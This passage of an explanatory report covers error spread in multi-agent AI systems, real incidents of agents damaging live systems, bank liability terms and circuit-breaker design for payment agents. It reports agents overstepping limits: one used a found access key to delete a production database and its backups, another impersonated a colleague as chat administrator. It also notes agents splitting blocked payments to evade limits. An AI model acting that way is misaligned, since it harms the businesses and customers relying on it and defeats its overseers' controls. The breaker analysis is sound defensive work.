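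The effect of shared false information also depended on how the agents were arranged. It cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 38% to 8% when every agent could message every other, but only from 34% to 28% when the agents revised their work in rounds of feedback. A wrong account number in the supplier file is an example of shared false information.

Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, predicts how far an error will spread. They run each task twice, once with a planted error and once without, and a separate model scores how much the text differs at each agent's input and output. From many such pairs, they estimate how strongly each agent responds to errors in what it receives. They then combine these estimates along the connections between the agents:

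ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

Here z is the measured size of the planted error. B describes which agents receive the error, and M describes how much of it appears in their output. As before, the powers of W describe how the error passes through successive handoffs, up to L, the number of handoffs in the longest route. The identity matrix I accounts for error that travels no further. C selects the final answer from the agents' outputs, and ŷ is the predicted error in that answer.

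REPA was good at predicting which conditions would be most affected. The rank correlation between its predicted order and the measured order was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final one. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 on scores from 0 to 1. It could therefore help a company decide which agent to protect first, but not how much money to set aside for losses. The scores are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues checked a scoring model against two stronger ones, but the predictions used an earlier scoring procedure that the check did not cover.

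An agent can also pass a false record to its own later steps. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) corrupted the record of completed steps that guided an agent through a series of bookings. One false "done" mark ruined the task in all 12 cases where it was the only corruption, because the agent skipped the step without objecting. Removing a true mark ruined the task in 7 of 14 cases. In the invoice process, a false "paid" mark would leave Marlow Fixings unpaid, and losing a true one could lead to a second payment. The bookings system also kept a log that the corruption didn't reach. Rebuilding the record from that log would have restored the right instruction at 409 of the 417 points where the corruption had changed it.

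### Do the results hold for the strongest models?

None of the main studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and several used models that were already old when the results came out.

| Study | Most capable models in the tested systems | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Agents from two collections published in 2025 | A wrong or missing answer |
| Singh and Pawar | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | A false figure in a report |
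| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Altered content or a wrong answer |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A failed benchmark task |
| Laban and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost or altered content |
| Wu | Mainly Qwen3-235B | A failure that automated checks missed |

Newer models make fewer errors of their own. In Laban and colleagues' test, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. If that pace has continued, today's best models should damage documents at much lower rates than those published.

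There is less reason to expect better models to remove errors they receive from elsewhere. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement when the input was clean, but false information in the shared input still lowered its accuracy by 21–33 percentage points. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. The proposed explanation is that larger models give more persuasive reasons, so other agents defer to them. This is a position paper, and its claim needs testing on current models. But even a more capable agent can't know that a well-formed supplier record is false unless it has something to compare it with.

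The experiments also provide little evidence about how much harm errors cause. Most of them count all wrong answers equally, whether acting on one would cost nothing or £18,400. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so there was nothing to reverse or recover.

Wang and colleagues describe one run from another collection in which an agent did change such a system. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the name back.

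## What has happened when AI agents acted on live systems, and who paid?

Few of the experiments let an agent change anything outside the test. Companies and individuals have let agents change live systems, and some of those agents have run up bills, given away money or deleted data. Public accounts of these incidents are much less detailed than the studies, but most show what went wrong first and why the next system accepted it.

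### The accounting agent that kept retrying

A global financial services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record. The tool failed, and the agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

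The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it, drawing on a news article, Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The company's name is not public.

The agent made at least four calls a second, and each cost about $3.33, so the harm came from their number. The first error was the corrupted value, which the agent apparently didn't create. The tool failed openly instead of returning a plausible wrong value, so the agent also had a clear warning. Like most agents in Kraishan's trials, this one evidently treated the failure as a problem, but it responded by trying harder. Each failed attempt led to another, a feedback loop with a gain of 1, so the process had no natural end. Somebody eventually noticed, but Churchill does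 not report who or how they stopped the agent.

Churchill blames the lack of a spending limit that would block the next paid call, which a dashboard that reports spending afterwards cannot do. That limit would have kept the bill down but done less to protect the live transactions, which the agent could disrupt only because it had permission to change the databases. Churchill therefore recommends that such agents only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. This matters particularly in reconciliation, because comparing two records proves little if the agent comparing them can edit one to match the other.

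Churchill also argues that no adversarial testing would have found the fault, since nobody attacked the agent. That is true of tests that imitate attackers, but a tester who gave the agent a damaged record and a broken tool, much as Kraishan did, might well have found it.

### A tip of a quarter of a million dollars

In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February, within three days of going live, it tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held. The agent put the loss at about $250,000. The incident opens *What happens to your money* (2026), an article by the comparison site Finder that the American radio station K99.1FM republished.

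A blockchain accepts a transfer if the sender controls the wallet and has enough in it, and Lobstar Wilde met both conditions. The blockchain had no record of the intended tip to compare with the amount sent. Unlike the tokens that Paxos created by mistake, Lobstar Wilde's money went to a stranger, and only that stranger could send it back.

The instruction to make no mistakes did not specify what would count as a mistake, and it could not block a transfer. Keeping most of the money in a second wallet that the agent could not use would have limited the loss, whatever the agent misunderstood.

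### Deleted databases and a lost television season

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS when it found an access key in the code it was scanning. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, it used the key to reach the live production database and deleted both the database and the backups. The agent later apologised, as Mallett reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026).

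In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The title quotes the agent's message, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered a report that an agent had deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the show was weeks from release. The production lost months of editing, and the season could not air.

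Antipov's case is a semantic error, like the payment to Marlow Fittings. The agent chose the wrong database, but the delete command was valid and the agent's login had permission to give it, so the database software carried it out. Unlike Antipov's agent, the PocketOS agent used a key that nobody seems to have meant it to have. In both cases the software checked the agent's credentials but could not check whether the deletion made sense.

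A backup makes a deletion reversible, but payments have no equivalent. The backup protects the data only if the login that can delete the original can't also delete the copy, and at PocketOS one key could delete both.

The agents' apologies are weak evidence of what went wrong. A model writes its explanation afterward from the record of its actions, and that explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong. An investigator should rely on the database and server logs instead.

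In these cases, people also had less time to step in than they did with the accounting agent. The accounting agent ran for most of an hour, so an automatic limit or an alert employee could have stopped it partway. Lobstar Wilde made a single transfer, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. To prevent harm of that kind, a control has to act before the agent's command reaches the downstream system.

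### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures hit American companies and agencies in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that flights across the country were halted for hours, Microsoft's Outlook and Teams were down for days, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the week of 16 November.

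The leading explanation involves AI models, which now find security flaws in software quickly and cheaply. Attackers can use similar models, so companies rush to install patches for these flaws, and some patches break other software that depends on the part they change. People approved these patches, so no AI agent was acting alone. If this explanation is right, the models' findings may all have been correct, and the trouble arose because they came faster than the organisations could test the fixes.

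Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. With 60 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one breakage is about 6%. With 1,200 it is about 70%, even if each fix is tested as well as before. Testing probably got worse, though. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full tests. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on patches and hired 1,000 contractors for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, Forlini reports.

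Officials and banks moved towards this explanation over about a week. The first detailed version came from three sources who told the *Washington Sun* what Wall Street executives and the NSA had said to members of Congress, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner then told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and the banks'. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke more generally of patching that caused "short-term disruption". On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed security patching and assured customers that their money was safe (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) attributed the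 same view to US officials that day.

Many people suspected a cyberattack, but Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 percent certain that it wasn't one. He described new technology running on top of very old computer systems. John Cosgrove, a security adviser, told Reuters that banks had used AI to cut costs and had built up technical problems they could no longer keep up with. Mullin's and Cosgrove's accounts both fit the patching explanation, since old and neglected systems are more likely to break when someone changes them.

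Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that there was no indication the outages were related. This doesn't contradict the patching explanation either, because separate organisations facing the same flood of patches can break their own systems in the same month without one failure causing another.

The evidence is strongest for the banks and the NSA, because Warner's spokesperson and Moynihan spoke specifically about those outages. It is weaker for the airlines, Microsoft and Apple. Moynihan is also not an independent source, since a bank would rather blame urgent security work than neglected systems. One of Reuters' sources said the federal banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has asked banks about the outages. If it publishes its findings, they would be better evidence.

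Experts also disagree about whether anyone did wrong. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that it was a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, considers it a necessary phase that will pass once companies fix the underlying flaws, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. That comparison is too kind to the banks, whose customers found out when their transactions failed, without the notice or diversion that a road authority provides.

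Installing fewer patches at once might have helped. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, told Reuters that researchers had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. Some attacks go undetected, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, but a bank could first test patches for the flaws most likely to be attacked and leave the rest for later.

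The same shortage of capacity could arise in the invoice process. If a clerk approves 50 payments a day and the agent starts to prepare 1,000, the clerk has one-twentieth of the time to check each one and will miss more errors.

### Why incidents do not give an error rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, is the broadest count of such cases cited here. Cyera screened more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents had harmed organisations, including 188 with no outside attacker.

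These figures can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many agent runs went well in the same period. If companies had run agents a million times, 188 failures would be one in about 5,300 runs, or one in about 5.3 million if they had run them a billion times. Either rate would leave out unreported failures.

Firms mostly choose what to disclose. Lobstar Wilde's mistake became known because the agent posted about it on X, and Mandiant's client has stayed anonymous. If the invoice company paid Marlow Fittings by mistake and got the £18,400 back, it would have no reason to disclose it. Public cases therefore tend to involve losses that were large, strange or impossible to hide.

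Cyera sorted 137 cases of damage to real systems, money or accounts by type. Its chart shows 69 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 29 cases of hidden corruption and 10 of financial harm. These add up to 138, and the accompanying text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, so the breakdown is only approximate. Deletions make up about half on either count. A company discovers a missing database almost at once but may never notice a few altered amounts in a ledger, so hidden corruption is probably much more common, relative to deletion, than in Cyera's count.

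The sums in the agent cases are small compared with those at Knight and Citibank, probably because few firms have yet let an agent move hundreds of millions of dollars unsupervised. The difference isn't evidence that agents are safer.

### Banks pass the loss to customers

In October 2026, American banks found that customers already had personal AI agents operating inside their accounts (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). The banks had not vetted these agents, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and others as racing to contain the risk. Within weeks, several of them had changed their terms or warned customers, as Colliander (2026) details in the Swedish article *Bankerna*.

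| Bank | Date in 2026 | What it told customers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details. A customer who lets in an outside AI anyway bears all losses, including those from unintended actions |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Customers should be wary of giving login details to AI agents |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | The customer bears the loss even if the AI tool leaks the login details or someone hacks it |
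| Wells Fargo | 24 November | The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer allowed |

PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens sent its customers a similar message by email.

*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank's new section covers business banking as well as personal accounts. The section treats any transaction from an agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent has permission, and it does not monitor what agents do. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof and show it on request, and they remain liable until the bank has been told. Wells Fargo's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, so it can't always see when they do.

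Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, has asked what happens if an agent carries on and the customer can prove they told it to stop. Colliander also mentions a commercial motive for the banks' caution. An agent that keeps moving a customer's savings to the highest interest rate would make deposits more expensive for the bank. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents.

Customers also bear the risk of investment decisions at all five trading platforms whose AI agent terms Finder reviewed: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, but it requires a separately funded account for the agent, which limits the loss to the money in that account. The investor protection scheme for American brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades that the customer never intended.

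### What the law settles and what it leaves open

A bank's terms apply only as far as the law allows, as Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge in theirs. In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is normally $50 if the consumer reports it missing within two business days.

If a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. For example, if you give a friend your card to buy groceries and the friend buys a television, the bank can treat the purchase as authorised, and you have to get the money from your friend. Wells Fargo's terms apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which is why they emphasise withdrawing permission.

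Under current US law, software can't own property or owe damages, so a court would have to assign any loss an AI agent causes to a user, a developer or an operator, according to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). No court or regulator has yet decided whether an agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. Banks can argue that the customer chose the agent and handed over the login, and that the bank had no say in either. But customers approve a goal and not each click, as marketing professor Kacy Kim put it. It is a stretch to call a transfer authorised when the customer neither asked for it nor could have foreseen it.

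The hardest cases involve an attacker. If a criminal steals a login and uses it directly, Regulation E protects the customer. If the criminal instead tricks the customer's agent into making the payment, the instruction comes from a system that the customer has given account access. Citi's terms put that loss on the customer, though whether they can lawfully do so is untested. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

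EU law also depends on authorisation, but under the second Payment Services Directive a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief uses a payer's card or login, the payer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If an AI agent makes a payment outside its instructions, the payer could argue that they never consented to it, and the bank could argue that giving a login to an unvetted agent was grossly negligent. The directive dates from 2015 and has no specific rule for this dispute.

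The company in the invoice example is in a weak position under either system. Regulation E protects only consumers, and EU law lets companies and their banks agree to drop some of the protections. The company also set up the agent to make payments, so it could hardly claim that the £18,400 payment was unauthorised. Under the British rule on account numbers, which follows the EU directive, the bank would not be at fault. The company would therefore lose whatever it could not recover from Marlow Fittings, unless its contract with the agent's supplier requires the supplier to pay.

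## Where should a circuit breaker sit, and what should trip it?

A company that may not get a wrong payment back needs a circuit breaker to limit the damage beforehand. Stock exchanges and software engineers designed circuit breakers for different problems, and an agent that pays invoices needs features of both designs.

### Trading halts

American exchanges adopted trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes a feedback loop in which falling prices scared traders into selling, which pushed prices down further and scared more traders. Under the original 1988 rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges later switched to percentages. According to the SEC, the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow until February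 2013.

The current ones are lower and use the S&P 500, a broader index. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, sets them out as falls from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

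Individual stocks have their own circuit breakers. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks the band extends 5%, 10% or 20% in each direction, depending on the stock's price and category. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Apart from the 20% closure, these halts end after a set time, because the pause itself gives traders time to find out what is happening and reconsider. A 15-minute pause does not fix a faulty agent. If it was sending duplicate payments when it was halted at 10:00, it will probably send them again when it resumes at 10:15.

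### The software pattern

In software, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service that the program calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, with names borrowed from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed:

- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set time, it opens.
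- **Open:** The breaker refuses every request immediately. When a timer runs out, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** A few trial requests go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes and normal service resumes. If any fails, it opens again.

A circuit breaker protects an overloaded service from a flood of retries and keeps the program from waiting for answers that won't come. *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, a developer's account of protecting Velida, an agent that answers questions about health data, describes a standard breaker that opens when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds.

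The breaker works poorly for payments because only failed calls trip it. When the agent pays Marlow Fittings instead of Marlow Fixings, the bank accepts the instruction, so the call counts as a success. Duplicate payments that the bank accepts also count as successes. Even if someone opened the breaker by hand, its half-open state would let trial payments through to the wrong account. Those payments would succeed, so the breaker would close and payments would resume.

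Two optional features are also dangerous here. An open breaker can return a default value instead of an error, which is fine when a web page shows yesterday's weather but not when the request is for an account number. The breaker can also record the requests it refuses and replay them when the service recovers. If those requests were duplicate payments, the replay would send them all.

The invoice company should therefore put its breaker between the agent and the bank, where a software breaker would sit, but should not copy the software breaker's trigger or automatic reset.

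### Six possible triggers

A breaker can measure several things, and each leaves some errors untouched. The limits in this table are examples for the invoice company.

| What the breaker measures | Example limit | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one payment | £50,000 | £1,840,000 paid on an £18,400 invoice | £18,400 paid to Marlow Fittings |
| Payments per minute | 5 | A loop that sends 11 copies a minute | One payment with two extra zeros |
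| Running total | £200,000 a day | Many ordinary payments that add up to too much | Up to ten copies of an £18,400 payment on a quiet day |
| Payments compared with invoices | The amount owed on each approved invoice | The second copy of a payment | The right amount paid to the wrong account |
| Error rate | 10% of calls in 30 seconds | A bank connection that keeps timing out | Any wrong payment that the bank accepts |
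| Spending on software | £100 an hour | The accounting agent's 15,000 paid calls | One cheap command that deletes a database |

The best way for the breaker to catch duplicate payments is to compare payments with invoices. The other limits have to allow for a busy day, so several duplicates can go out before the breaker trips. The comparison needs a list of approved invoices that the agent can't edit. It should use amounts rather than the number of payments, because the company may pay a large invoice in instalments.

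The running total is a cruder measure, but it works even if the invoice list is wrong, and it also catches errors that arrive in small pieces. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, from the security company Adversa AI, gives an invented example in which one agent raises prices when stock is low and another orders less stock when prices are high. A misread stock count starts a spiral that takes the price from $100 to $298 in ten rounds. The average rise is about 11.5% a round, so a rule that blocked any single rise above 20% might never trip. A rule that blocked any price more than 25% above the last one a person had approved would keep the price at or below $125.

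Size limits need a running total beside them because an agent trying to finish its task may respond to a breaker's refusal of a £60,000 payment by splitting it into two payments of £30,000. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, addresses the same problem in trading. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says traders should not be able to get past a limit by splitting up a blocked order. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that an algorithm sends and compare the sum with the original order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop can't exceed it.

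None of the six triggers catches the original payment to Marlow Fittings or an error small and slow enough to stay under every limit.

### How large can the loss get?

Suppose a fault makes the agent send the £18,400 payment about 11 times a minute, each time with a new reference, so that roughly £200,000 leaves each minute. A breaker trips when the running total reaches £200,000, but the stop takes 30 seconds to reach the bank connection. It trips after one minute, and another £100,000 leaves during the delay, so the company loses £300,000. Without a breaker, if a person noticed after 45 minutes, the length of time Knight's router ran, the company would lose £9 million.

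In general:

worst loss = limit + (flow rate × stopping delay)

The actual loss is usually smaller, because some of the payments that count towards the limit are genuine. The formula also shows that for fast systems, the delay matters more than the limit. At £200,000 a minute, halving the limit cuts the worst loss by £100,000, and halving the delay cuts it by £50,000. At £2 million a minute, the worst loss is £1.2 million. Halving the limit still saves only £100,000, but halving the delay now saves £500,000.

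The company can remove the delay if every payment has to pass through the breaker. Before releasing a payment, the breaker adds the amount to the running total and refuses the payment if the sum would exceed the limit. The worst loss is then the limit itself, £200,000. This works only if the breaker counts each payment when it releases it, without waiting for the bank's confirmation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) likewise requires trading firms to count orders towards their limits as soon as they send them.

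The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- The breaker must stay open until a person resets it. If a limit of £200,000 an hour merely refuses payments until the next hour begins, an unnoticed fault can cost £4.8 million in a day.
- All agents must share one total. Ten agents with separate limits of £200,000 can lose £2 million between them.
- The breaker must look inside batches. If the agent sends 500 payments in one file and the breaker counts the file as one action, the whole file leaves before the total changes.

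### Just before the payment, beyond the agent's reach

The breaker belongs immediately before the irreversible step, which in the invoice process is step 5, when the instruction goes to the bank. A breaker can stop only the errors that arise before it. KfW's staff had already approved the payments that its software then repeated, and Knight had no check on the orders leaving its router. A breaker at the last point before the bank can catch errors from all the earlier steps, including ones nobody anticipated. If the agent can do other things that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, each of those actions needs its own breaker.

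The agent must also be unable to change the limit, reset the breaker or bypass it. Instructions alone didn't stop Lobstar Wilde, and a password doesn't help if the agent can find it, just as the PocketOS agent found an access key.

The European Commission's regulation offers a useful model in its rules for brokers that let clients trade through the broker's connection to an exchange. The client may have its own controls, but every order must also pass through the broker's controls, and only the broker may set or change their limits. The company should treat its agent like such a client. It could ask the bank to enforce the limit, or run the breaker on a separate system with a login the agent can't access.

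A cheaper method is to give the agent its own bank account, as Robinhood requires for customers' trading agents, and deposit only enough each morning to cover that day's approved invoices. The account must have no overdraft or automatic top-up, because either would let the agent spend more than the deposit.

When the breaker isn't working properly, it should fail closed. If the database that holds the running total is down, for example, the breaker can't check whether the next payment is within the limit, so it should block the payment. For most invoices, this means the supplier gets paid a day late. But in some fields a sudden stop is dangerous, and the European Commission requires trading firms to be able to shut their systems down without creating disorder in the market. Even the invoice company has a few payments that can't wait, such as wages and taxes.

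For those payments it needs an exception procedure. Under the EU's strict version, a firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only if risk management staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. An exception procedure is better than a breaker that lets everything through when it fails, because the exception covers one payment and leaves the limit in place for the rest.

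### Why the exit is not the only place

A breaker at the exit acts only after the agent has done the work. A limit on outgoing payments would not have stopped the accounting agent from making $50,000 worth of calls to other software. A breaker placed earlier can stop that kind of waste.

Velida compares the costs in an example where an overloaded database refuses requests. Without a breaker, the agent keeps trying, makes 50 tool calls and sends the whole conversation to the model each time, at a cost of about $2. With a breaker, the agent gives up after three calls, tells the user that the data is unavailable, and spends about one cent. These figures are estimates for a small personal project. Retries cost more with agents than with ordinary programs because each one can involve another paid call to a model with a long prompt.

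Work also piles up while the exit is blocked. If the agent keeps drafting 11 payments a minute after the breaker trips, there will be 660 drafts after an hour, and someone will have to separate the genuine ones from the copies. The exit breaker should therefore also suspend the agent when it trips.

The earlier breakers can follow the ordinary software pattern and reset themselves, because a trial request that only looks something up does no harm. But they can't replace the exit breaker, because if that one fails or is missing, there is no limit on the possible loss. When an early breaker fails, the company pays for wasted work, but the exit breaker still caps the payments. A company that can build only one breaker should put it at the exit, and add the early ones when its agent's software bills become large enough to matter.

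### What a stop can cost

Circuit breakers sometimes stop work that was fine. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro mentions a 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. A permissions change caused a database query to return duplicate results, which made a configuration file larger than usual. The file was valid, but another component enforced its size limit as designed and rejected the file, which contributed to the outage.

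If the company sets each limit so that only 1% of normal days cross it, one limit causes two or three false stops over 250 working days. Six limits that trip independently cause at least one false stop on 5.9% of days, or about 15 days a year. Raising the limits reduces false stops, but under the loss formula each pound added to a limit also adds a pound to the worst loss. The company can find a reasonable level by running the past year's payments through the proposed limits and counting how often they would have tripped.

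A stop can also leave a transaction half done. If the breaker blocks the payment at step 5 but the agent still carries out step 6, the ledger shows the invoice as settled and nobody pays it. The company can prevent this by posting payments to the ledger only when the bank confirms them. Cleaning up after a stop can cause failures too. Vaccaro also describes an outage at Microsoft's Azure Front Door, where an automated system correctly blocked faulty data, but the clean-up triggered a dormant bug in another component.

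An agent may treat a refused payment as a temporary fault and retry, or look for another way to pay, such as a company card. The refusal message should therefore state clearly that the stop is deliberate, and the limit should cover every payment method the agent can use. After a reset, the company should release the waiting payments gradually. The half-open state is useful here if someone has already removed the duplicates and confirmed that the fault is gone.

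### Do halts calm markets?

On an exchange, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and China's first market-wide breaker is the best-known example. From the start of 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

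China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it at once. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% are further apart. But the breaker may not have been the only cause of China's falls. Investors were already worried about the economy, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The economists Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing showed in a 2024 theoretical model how a breaker can have this effect. As prices fall toward the limit, the prospect of a halt lowers them further and makes them more volatile, so they are more likely to reach it. The model doesn't measure how often real breakers do harm.

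The American evidence is more favourable, though not strong. The 7% breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, according to the broker moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. The S&P 500 closed about 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March, but it never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. But its members had helped to design and run the system, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt. Well-spaced halts probably do little harm, but this evidence does not establish that they calm markets.

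This uncertainty matters less for the invoice company, whose breaker only has to block payments, not calm anyone. But a similar rush could happen there if departments learn that payments stop at £200,000 a day. They may mark their own invoices as urgent to get them through first, and the total would then reach the limit earlier. Staff should know that a limit exists and whom to call when it trips, but the company shouldn't display how much of it is left.

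### Kill functions in EU trading rules

The most detailed legal requirements for breakers apply to firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's regulation requires these firms to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of the orders that they have sent but that exchanges have not yet carried out. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* shows this rule as applicable since January 2018. The regulation also requires several automatic controls that act without anyone pressing a button:

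- Before an order leaves, the firm must check its price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages it sends.
- After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- When something unexpected happens, the monitoring system must alert staff within five seconds.

The rule on repeated executions comes closest to what the invoice company needs, because it stops a process that is running without errors and requires a person to restart it. The alert is less useful by itself. At £200,000 a minute, about £17,000 leaves in five seconds, but if staff then take five minutes to act, the loss passes £1 million.

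A kill function cannot undo completed trades. At the invoice company, it could therefore cancel only payments scheduled for a later date. The trading firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. A company with several agents should likewise label every payment with the agent that made it, so that it can stop a faulty agent without stopping the others.

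Exchanges need a kill function as well. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as it appears in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. They must also limit how many orders each member can send per second. The receiving system therefore has its own breaker, which still works if the sender's has failed. Banks could offer business customers the same protection against duplicate payments.

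ESMA's briefing of February 2026 adds detail to these rules but isn't binding. It followed a 2024 review of firms' controls, which ESMA and national regulators carried out because of a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had the controls but applied them in different ways, and not always robustly. Firms must have hard blocks, which traders can't override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn traders at a lower threshold and which traders may dismiss. It advises firms to make traders do something active to dismiss them, such as entering the order again.

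A soft block is a poor control if the agent receives the warning, because the agent can easily re-enter the payment. The system should hold the payment and send the warning to a person. ESMA notes that the trading rules don't specifically address AI, but it suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain or modify a machine learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. The invoice company should likewise recheck its limits whenever it changes the agent's model.

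### What standards for agents ask for

No comparable law covers agents that pay invoices, but security guidance does. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes cascading failures as ASI08 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Adversa AI quotes its definition, which concerns the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". A wrong account number therefore falls under ASI08 only once other systems copy it or send repeated payments to it.

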